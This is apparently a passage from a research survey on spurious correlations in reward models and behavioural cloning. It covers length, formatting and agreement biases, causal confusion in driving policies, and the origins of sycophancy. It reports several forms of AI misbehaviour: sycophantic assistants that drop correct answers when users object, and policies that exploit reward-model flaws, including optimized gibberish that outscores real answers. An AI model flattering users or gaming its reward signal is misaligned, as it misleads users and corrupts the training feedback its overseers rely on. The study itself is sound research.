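If reward models learn to favor length because the longer answer wins more often in the training data, removing that imbalance should help. The team discarded pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer won exactly as often as it lost. They then measured how strongly the new reward model's scores correlated with length across eight answers to the same prompt.

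| | Accuracy, before / after balancing | Correlation of score and length, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% / 52.6% | 0.72 / −0.13 |
| RLCD | 80% / 73.1% | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| Stack | 70% / 61.9% | 0.55 / −0.09 |

Balancing the WebGPT data removed the length correlation, but the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from training on fewer pairs. Another part may come from the test pairs, if they kept their original imbalance, because length would still have helped predict preferences there and the balanced model had not learned to use it. Even so, the model seems to have learned little about WebGPT answers apart from their length.

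Stack performed best. Its reward model's scores no longer correlated with length, but the model still performed 12 points better than chance. The policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reward training, and annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. Since the standard reward model's scores rose with length, it would probably have ranked these two policies in the wrong order, as the robot reward models did.

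The remaining correlation of 0.62 on RLCD may not reflect a length bias, although Singhal and colleagues take it as a sign that the bias is difficult to remove. A reward model that ignored length would also show a correlation if longer answers contained more of what it rewarded. RLCD answers average only 45 tokens in the dataset, so an extra sentence could easily add something useful. Rewriting the same answer at different lengths would separate the two explanations.

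One other change to the data lowered the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. It added pairs in which the losing answer to a prompt is preferred to a winning answer to a different prompt, so the reward model has to check whether an answer fits its question. The correlation fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.43 on RLCD and 0.37 on Stack. The method doesn't target length, but the model apparently relied less on length because it had something else to learn.

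### Easy examples

To find out how the bias arises, the team tracked training pairs over five passes through the data, recording how far the reward model scored the labelled winner above the loser. For most pairs this gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model scored the winner much higher, the winner was usually the longer answer, and when it confidently preferred the loser, the loser was nearly always longer. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where length also accounted for the largest share of the reward gain.

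Singhal and colleagues infer that a few easy pairs, which length happens to explain, may dominate training while the rest have little effect. A follow-up test only partly supports this. Retraining on the low-confidence pairs cut the reward's correlation with length from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. The closest robot parallel is probably the Itch Scratching task, where the network also appeared to rely on simpler correlations.

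Further experiments in the paper's appendix narrow down the cause. DPO, which has no separate reward model, also lengthened the answers on all three datasets. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the original. But a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness had a negative length correlation, about −0.3, and training on it did not lengthen the answers, presumably because a refusal is short and harmless. The direction of the length bias therefore depends on what the labels reward.

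### Five newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how well that worked, using four recent reward models and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. One of the recent models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

To test length, they paired correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, each about 170 to 180 words long. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, which should not change which solution scores higher. The first two columns of the table show how often the correct solution won, and the third shows this for the padded version after a correction explained in the next part. The last column covers agreement with the user.

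| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct but padded | Padded, after correction | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 30.8% |

The old model gives padded answers higher scores, while the recent ones lower the scores of padded answers so much that they often score a wrong answer above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, however, the recent models' scores rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for DeBERTa). The two findings are compatible because a longer answer to an open question may have more content,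 unlike a padded maths solution. Lamparth and colleagues regard part of the correlation as irreducible, and cite evidence from Hu and colleagues that scores rise with length when the additional words carry information.

**Confidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Even when both versions of a maths answer were wrong, so that hedging was appropriate, the four recent models scored the hedged version higher in at most 5.6% of cases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that adding a reassurance to the worse answer and a warning to the better one could also reverse their order. That test isolates the effect of phrasing less well, because a warning that an answer may be misleading is arguably evidence about the answer.

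**Agreement.** In this test, the user's message includes a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". A reward model that is unsure might reasonably defer to the user, so Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the model scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The filter works less well for DeBERTa, whose accuracy on the maths problems was close to chance, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. The test doesn't show whether the models learned agreement from labellers who liked it or from some correlate of good answers.

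Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list (position bias). The reward models were also weakly sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. All five gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This style finding is the least secure of their results, because that model's style may simply be more common in better answers.

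### Subtracting a direction

The correction in the table changes the reward model's internal activations and needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged h over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of length. With that direction scaled to unit length as p, the correction removes whatever part of h lies along it:

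```
h_corrected = h − (p · h) p
```

The length correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in every model, whether the model had favored padded or concise answers. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to chance because it had relied almost entirely on length for these problems. Removing a direction for hedging almost eliminated the average penalty on uncertain answers. Position bias shrank in some models and did not change in others. The length correction did little harm elsewhere, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

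The team also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. Removing the length direction brought the correlation between score and length close to zero, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounts for that entire gain, as its accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four, more recent models, the correction made scores less biased but hardly changed accuracy.

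The same correction did not work for agreement. On one benchmark, it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with wrong users more often after the correction (88.7%, up from 75.6%). These models seem to represent helpful and harmful agreement in similar ways. A linear classifier for telling the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The authors expect that style will also be hard to correct with a single direction.

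A bias that can be removed may still be connected to others. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues' finding that exploits of length and of agreement occupy nearly the same region inside a reward model, and that a policy trained to exploit one also exploited the other more.

### Format, and how to read a preference rate

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a program can strip the headings, bold type and bullets from an answer without changing its words. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) define format bias as the difference in score between the formatted and stripped versions. They found internal features that respond to Markdown, mostly in the first few layers of the network, and switched off ten of them in six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate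 style. This is good evidence that formatting had caused some of the errors.

A reward model's preference rate on matched pairs shows how consistent a bias is, but little about its size. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that reward models chose the more structured of two matched answers 89.5% of the time. In a sample of their training data, when only one of the two answers contained a list, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. This gap need not mean that training greatly exaggerated the labellers' preference, because the Bradley-Terry formula can produce such a jump by itself. Under that formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this bonus would give the list the higher score in every pair with the same content, and so choose it 100% of the time.

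Comparing the reward models with people on the same pairs is more informative. The people in that study also liked lists, and disagreed with the reward models about them in only about 15% of cases, but they disagreed about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. Across all five features tested, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

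A small amount of bad data can create a format bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs in which a bold version of an answer beats an identical plain one. These pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, and the resulting reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time. For lists, the added pairs made up 1.4% of the data and the rate was 92.5%. The two-feature calculation explains why so few pairs are enough. The content is the same on both sides, so only the formatting can explain the label, and these pairs almost alone determine the weight on formatting. Pairs built this way would remove the influence of a distractor, instead of creating it, if they were labeled correctly.

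Other tests use pairs where style and quality conflict. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which people had rejected the longer, more heavily formatted answer. The models agreed with the human choice only 32.8% of the time on average, with scores from 20.3% to 50.7%. These scores are low partly because of how the pairs were selected. If length and formatting are even weak evidence of quality, a good reward model will do worse than usual on pairs where that evidence is misleading. The same models averaged 52.5%, close to chance, on the hard part of RM-Bench. That result is harder to justify because correctness decides the label there.

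Benchmarks without such a conflict may make reward models look better than they are. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that separate the better answers from the worse ones in RewardBench 2. Without any hint of what to look for, the search found length and formatting cues in several of the benchmark's six parts, but none in the part on following precise instructions. A reward model could get some of its accuracy from those cues.

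### The robot pattern, in part and in full

The experiments by Singhal and colleagues don't clearly show reward misidentification. Their reward models were much less accurate on held-out comparisons than the robot ones, and the WebGPT model's accuracy was low enough to show that it was a poor model. The trained policies also beat the starting policy.

Newer measurements of the trained policies look similar. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models twice, once with the reward model that had done worst in their style tests and once with a version they had edited to depend less on style. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

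| | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Trained on the original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained on the original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

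Training with the original, biased reward raised quality slightly, but it also increased verbosity and sycophancy. The harm from the bias is visible only in comparison with a better reward. Qwen3-4B's quality rose by 0.05 points with the original reward and by 0.29 with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B reached the same quality with both rewards, but its responses were longer with the original.

Several differences could explain why the outcome was milder than in the robot experiments, where most policies failed. The robot labels came from the true reward, mostly for pairs that were easy to tell apart, while people often disagree about answers, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. A pretrained language model already writes acceptable answers before reward training, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to them. Length and structure are also often useful to the reader. The measured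 gains may also be overstated, because language models did the grading in both studies. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose Markdown over plain text with identical content in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators, though on only 30 pairs.

The full robot pattern does appear in text when the search has no such restraints. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to search for high-scoring text that did not have to be language. Their main target was Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues had measured at 89.4% on RewardBench 2. This model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. The optimized gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another, where all 800 samples scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second reward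 model failed in the same way.

Unfamiliar input alone does not explain this, since random gibberish scored −3.4. The reward model correctly gives nearly all nonsense low scores, and optimization found the exceptions, much as the robot policy found an arm movement that hardly occurred in the training runs. The robot policies reached their bad behaviour more easily, through ordinary training, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to remove both the KL penalty and the requirement to write in a language.

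## Correlations created by the demonstrator's own behaviour

A demonstrator's habits can introduce spurious features into the training data. Researchers have studied this most closely in behavioural cloning, where a policy learns to copy demonstrations, and the clearest cases involve driving.

Suppose a driver is either braking or accelerating at every step of a recording, and switches between the two once in 20 steps on average. A policy that repeats the driver's last action will predict the next one correctly 95% of the time, missing only the steps where the driver decides to switch. A policy that watches the road and the traffic lights, but misjudges them one time in ten, will be right only 90% of the time. Copying therefore scores better both in training and on held-out recordings. When the policy drives the car, however, the last action is its own. If the car starts at rest with the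 brake on, the copying policy brakes at every step and the car never moves.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. The second condition can easily hold by accident, since two consecutive camera frames can show whether the car was speeding up.

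### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of the problem. In its example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and an identical network receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. The first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second has to attend to pedestrians and drives well.

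Their causal graph explains why the light is such a tempting cue:

```
previous state and action  →  everything the policy observes now
some of what it observes   →  the demonstrator's next action
```

The brake light predicts the next action without causing it, because the previous moment influences both the light and the real causes of the action. For example, if the driver braked a second ago because a pedestrian stepped out, the light is on and the pedestrian is usually still in the road. Once the policy is driving, the light depends on the policy's own braking, so the old correlation breaks, even though a pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake.

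De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). They added the previous action to the policy's input, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. All the cloned policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

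Measurements from MountainCar suggest why the network would use the previous action as a cue. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707, so the cue was a better predictor than one of the causes. A standard statistical test could not separate the cue from the causes either. Once the test took the previous moment into account, all three variables carried less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The test fails because the previous moment fully determines the real causes, so they add no further information. The team therefore used interventions to find the causes.

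In these tests the experimenters had planted the cue. For evidence that it arises naturally, they reproduced results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which compared two driving policies trained in the video game GTA V. The policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
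|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

History made the policy better at predicting the demonstrator and worse at driving. Collisions varied so widely that this row alone would be weak evidence, but all three driving measures got worse. Wang and colleagues still expected history to be very useful for planning or reinforcement learning. People keep adding it because it contains real information about the road.

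### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the problem that occurs even when the policy has no record of past actions. Their policy received only one camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped for the next step, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They use the term "inertia problem" for the result, in which the car stopped too often and then had trouble starting again.

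"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" compares policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. It counts an episode as an inertia failure if the car sat still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the amount of training data increased. In most test conditions, 10 hours gave the best results overall. More hours did not help because they mostly repeated common situations. They also gave the policies more examples of a real correlation in the demonstrator's behaviour, since a car waiting at a red light usually keeps waiting.

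The policy needs speed to decide when to brake, so removing it from the input would not be a good solution. Speed is a relevant feature that the policy uses in the wrong way, like the spoon's position in the robot feeding task. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, to make it rely more on visual cues. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

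Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that more throttle means fewer stuck cars but more collisions, so they add the two failure rates when comparing methods. The same trade-off seems to appear between two of Codevilla and colleagues' policies that differed only in their random seed. One collided more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

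Wen and colleagues measured copying directly by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. They did the same for the demonstrator. The cloned policies were more predictable than the demonstrator in all six simulated control tasks, with a prediction error about 3 times smaller for the running robot HalfCheetah and about 38 times smaller for Humanoid. Across the tasks, more predictable policies tended to earn less of the demonstrator's reward, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

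### Causal confusion or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. In the usual definition, a state and an action are confounded only if observing the state and setting it by experiment lead to different predictions about the action. This requires an unrecorded common cause, but in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the previous state and action were both recorded. Behavioural cloning would recover the demonstrator's policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy.

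They blame covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which a model's inputs change, and particularly covariate shift driven by feedback. A small error changes the policy's next input, and the unfamiliar input makes another error more likely. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the demonstrator's situations, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case, instead of Tε. In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 wrong steps instead of 0.1.

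To support this, they showed that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations did well on standard benchmarks. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the demonstrator's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,487. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had reported weak results for cloning. With better optimization and different networks, cloning performed reasonably well. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to bring out the failures engineers see in real cars.

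Spencer and colleagues seem right about the tests with a planted action, where more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap. Their argument applies less well to the stuck cars. A competent driver almost never sits at a green light for no reason, so even unlimited recordings of such drivers would show little about how to recover from it. The demonstrator in those experiments was also a program with access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the policy had one camera image, so some causes of the demonstrator's actions were hidden from the policy. Spencer and colleagues concede that hidden causes would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

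*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) helps explain why using history helps some policies and harms others. Its framework distinguishes hidden causes that the demonstrator can see from noise that nobody sees. In its airline pricing example, staff know about seasonal events that the records omit, and past prices can help a learner infer those events. But operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the profit margin, also affect the final price. These costs affect both past and present prices, so a learner that uses history can mistake their effect for the staff's policy.

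If feedback causes the problem, it should disappear in language models wherever a model's output doesn't return as its input, whereas hidden causes can produce it without any feedback.

### Newer policies and newer shortcuts

Some modern robot policies avoid the copycat problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a policy's last action predicts its current one, and compared the result with the same measure for the demonstrations. On three simulated tasks, older policies that output a single best guess copied their own past actions more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise, had the opposite fault. By this measure, their actions depended on past actions roughly 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did, even though the policies received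 a long history. The demonstrators' habit was the same in both cases, so the type of policy helps determine which fault appears.

History can still mislead these newer policies. In one task from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot enters a seven-digit code on buttons that change places in every episode, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. The researchers also trained the network to predict that number. The network got better at counting on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-perfect demonstrations contain few of the histories that follow a mistake.

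Ordinary driving tests can miss this kind of fault because cars in recorded traffic usually keep moving as they were. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite evidence that a simple network using the car's own motion can beat far more complex systems on such tests. Their benchmark keeps one second of real driving from the Waymo dataset and changes the destination, so the car may have to turn or change lanes where the original driver went straight. A planner that only continues the car's past motion will then miss the new destination.

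The way people collect demonstrations creates another kind of correlation in large datasets for general-purpose robots. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. Each project has its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the view often reveals the task. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers then reproduced the fault on a real robot by training a policy on one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

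For two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, Xing and colleagues derive how closely task and viewpoint are linked:

```
link = 4 / (D + 4)
```

D is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits. The link between viewpoint and task is 1 when D is 0 and falls to 0.25 when D is 12. It never reaches zero, because the viewpoint still indicates which sub-dataset an episode came from. Filming the same tasks from both viewpoints can remove the link. Unlike the copycat problem, this fault doesn't require feedback, since the policy can choose the wrong task from the first image.

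In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues reviewed these cases in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They write that each case has needed its own fix, apart from the general but labour-intensive remedy of asking an expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, and that no fix has been shown to transfer from one case to another. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that fixes can't transfer, but some results suggest that they may not. An extra prediction task helped Codevilla and colleagues' cars but badly harmed the robot entering a code. Sobol Mark and colleagues also found that Torne and colleagues' remedy, which trains a policy to predict its past actions, worked only on certain tasks.

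Guo and colleagues study a new case in which a small network learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a person takes over. The training target is the person's action minus the large model's action. If the network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can subtract that action and learn the person's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the whole action, regardless of the amount of data. But learning the whole action is a problem only for a small network with few examples, so the harm still depends on data. This case therefore resembles the brake light example less than the shared name suggests.

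### The counterpart in writing

Supervised (or instruction) fine-tuning is the text counterpart of behavioural cloning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Wen and colleagues' second condition therefore fully holds, because the input contains all the model's past actions. Their first condition holds only weakly for individual words, which rarely repeat, but strongly for properties that change slowly, such as tone or the side an answer has taken.

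Basing the next action on previous ones is less of a mistake in writing than in driving, because a writer's next word depends on the words already on the page, while a driver at a green light has no reason to brake just because the car was braking before. The greater risk for text probably comes from information the writer knew but left out.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this risk with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and the results correctly learns that the chosen box contains the prize. If the model has to choose for itself, it can only guess, but it treats its guess as if the expert had made it. This error, which the paper calls a self-delusion, leads the model to predict the prize with certainty when the chance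 is one half.

With repeated choices, the delusion can persist despite bad results. Their simulation has five slot machines. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Seeing the expert pick a machine should multiply the odds that it is the best, compared with any other, by 6 (0.6 / 0.1). A failure to pay out should divide those odds by 3. So if the model counts its own pick as the expert's, the odds double even when the machine fails to pay out. In three runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on the wrong machine twice. A model that learned only from the results of its own choices found the best machine in all three.

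The language model version is an imagined conversation with a fast-food chatbot. The chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write that an item is on the menu have usually seen the menu, so the statement is good evidence when a person wrote it but no evidence when the model guessed it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation reveals what the writer knew, and large when the conversation is ambiguous.

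They also distinguish this problem from covariate shift. Because the demonstrator's knowledge is missing from the data, neither more data nor a more capable network removes the bias. This is the hidden-cause case that Spencer and colleagues conceded. The evidence for this mechanism is mathematics, a toy simulation and an invented dialogue, which show that it is possible but not how often it affects a real chatbot. Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, because it lets the model learn from the results of its own guesses.

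### Habits in the responses that people compare

A reward model for text often learns from responses written by a language model rather than from demonstrations, but the way those responses are written can also create correlations. Suppose the language model adds headings whenever a response covers a lot of material. People who choose the fuller answer for its content will then usually choose the one with headings, and the reward model may learn to reward the headings too. The feeding robot's frontal approaches misled its reward model in a similar way.

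Preference comparisons give some protection against these correlations that behavioural cloning lacks, because a habit that appears equally in both responses cancels out. If one model wrote both responses and always uses headings, the labels provide no evidence about headings. A habit creates a false cue only when it varies along with quality.

This protection weakens when the two responses come from different models. If a stronger model usually writes in one style and a weaker model in another, style shows which model wrote the response, much as the camera position showed which task the robot was doing. The reward model can then predict many labels from style alone. This may explain the weak preference for one language model's style that Fein and colleagues found, although they did not identify its cause. The robot results suggest that more varied prompts would weaken such a cue, but that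 removing it would require good and bad responses in both styles.

### What returns in long tasks

Whether the driving results apply to text depends on which model we mean and what it is doing.

| Part of the driving mechanism | Reward model scoring a finished response | Language model writing one response | Language model in a long conversation or agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits in the data create a false cue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
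| People acted on information the model lacks | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| The model's output becomes its next input | No | Yes, within the response | Yes, and its actions also change what it sees |
| Early errors lead to unfamiliar inputs | No | Within the response | Over many turns |

A reward model that scores finished responses has no feedback loop. If it overrates one long answer, that error doesn't change the next answer it scores, so it can't get stuck the way a car can, and the T²ε bound doesn't apply. It may still be given unfamiliar responses, but only because training has changed the policy that writes them. Spencer and colleagues' explanation of the driving failures therefore doesn't extend to this kind of reward model. Xing and colleagues' explanation does, because it doesn't depend on feedback.

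The same loop occurs when a language model works as an agent, because it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command with the whole record in view. If each step had three possible outcomes, 20 steps would allow about 3.5 billion different records, and demonstrations by competent people would contain few in which the same command had failed five times. An agent that kept repeating the failed command would be the closest textual counterpart to a car that stays stopped. The robot results make such repetition plausible, but agents have advantages over those robots. Error messages are often more informative than a camera image, and reinforcement learning on long tasks gives the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

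Even then, the feedback affects the policy, not the reward model. A reward model that compares complete records of agent tasks scores each one after the task ends. It is part of the feedback loop only if its scores help choose the next step during the task, because a wrong score then changes the situation it scores next.

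## Correlations created by the people who label

In the main robot benchmarks, a formula decides which of two runs is better, so a person's liking for the look of a fast-spinning joint can't affect the comparison. The labels for language model training come from people or AI judges, who may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, or the more agreeable one because it is pleasant to read. Length or agreement then affects the labels themselves, which makes it an unwanted influence rather than a distractor and changes what more data can achieve.

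### Sycophancy in human preference data

Sycophancy is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. The best-known study of its origins is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date, were sycophantic. For example, when the user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

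The team then looked for a source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The team used these features to predict which response people had chosen:

```
P(A preferred to B) = σ(a1·f1 + a2·f2 + ... + a23·f23)
```

Each f is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each a is a fitted weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in score written as a weighted sum of named features. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

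Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won, although an authoritative tone predicted this better in some versions of the analysis. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points, so a response with a feature that strong would win about 56% of otherwise equal pairs. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

This doesn't prove that agreement swayed the labellers. Users are often right, and a response that agrees with them is then also true. The analysis controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If some of those judgements were wrong, the analysis could attribute to agreement some of the effect of truthfulness, and agreement would partly be a distractor.

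In another experiment, crowd-workers judged responses to 266 common misconceptions, choosing between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception. To make the false responses persuasive, the researchers had a reward model pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher for 45% of the hardest ones. When the correction had no explanation, that model scored the false response higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

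Well-written false arguments probably misled the crowd-workers. A wish to have their own opinions confirmed is a less likely explanation, because they were judging a conversation between someone else and an assistant. A designer would want to exclude both influences, but they call for different changes. Access to reference works would help a labeller who can't spot the error, but might do little for one who enjoys being agreed with.

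Preference labels are also unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and two of the three forms they tracked increased during that training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models from five families, from the base model to the released one. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint that had gone through later training. Later training starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so this result alone doesn't show that preference labels caused the behavior.

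### More data, and a more reliable bonus for flattery

Suppose labellers prefer the response that agrees with the user in 56% of otherwise equal pairs. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score bonus of 0.24 for agreement. With only 100 such pairs, there is about a one in ten chance that the agreeing response loses more often than it wins, in which case the reward model would learn to penalize agreement. With 10,000 pairs, the estimated bonus would fall between 0.20 and 0.28 about 95% of the time, so the reward model would almost certainly learn to favour agreement.

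Adding more pairs that separate the features shrinks the weight on a distractor such as joint speed towards zero. With flattery, which the labellers like, more pairs would only give a more exact estimate of how much they like it. A designer could use that estimate to subtract the flattery bonus from the reward, but the labels can't determine whether it should be subtracted.

Held-out accuracy is also a less reliable guide here than in the robot experiments, because the test labels contain the same unwanted influence as the training labels. On otherwise equal pairs, a reward model that favours agreement will match 56% of the labels, and one that ignores it will match 50%. A team that picks the reward model with the highest test accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that favours agreement.

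### Separating people's tastes from the reward model's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* helps to separate the two, because both people and reward models judged its rewritten responses. For each of five features, a language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewritten versions were compared with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should affect both.

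Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models were all trained on the same preference dataset.

| Feature added | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Agreement among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | 89.5% | About as often | 80.7% |
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Agreement with the user | Less often than people | About 50% | 74.1% |

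The fifth feature was vagueness, and the reward models chose the vaguer response about 61% of the time. Three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

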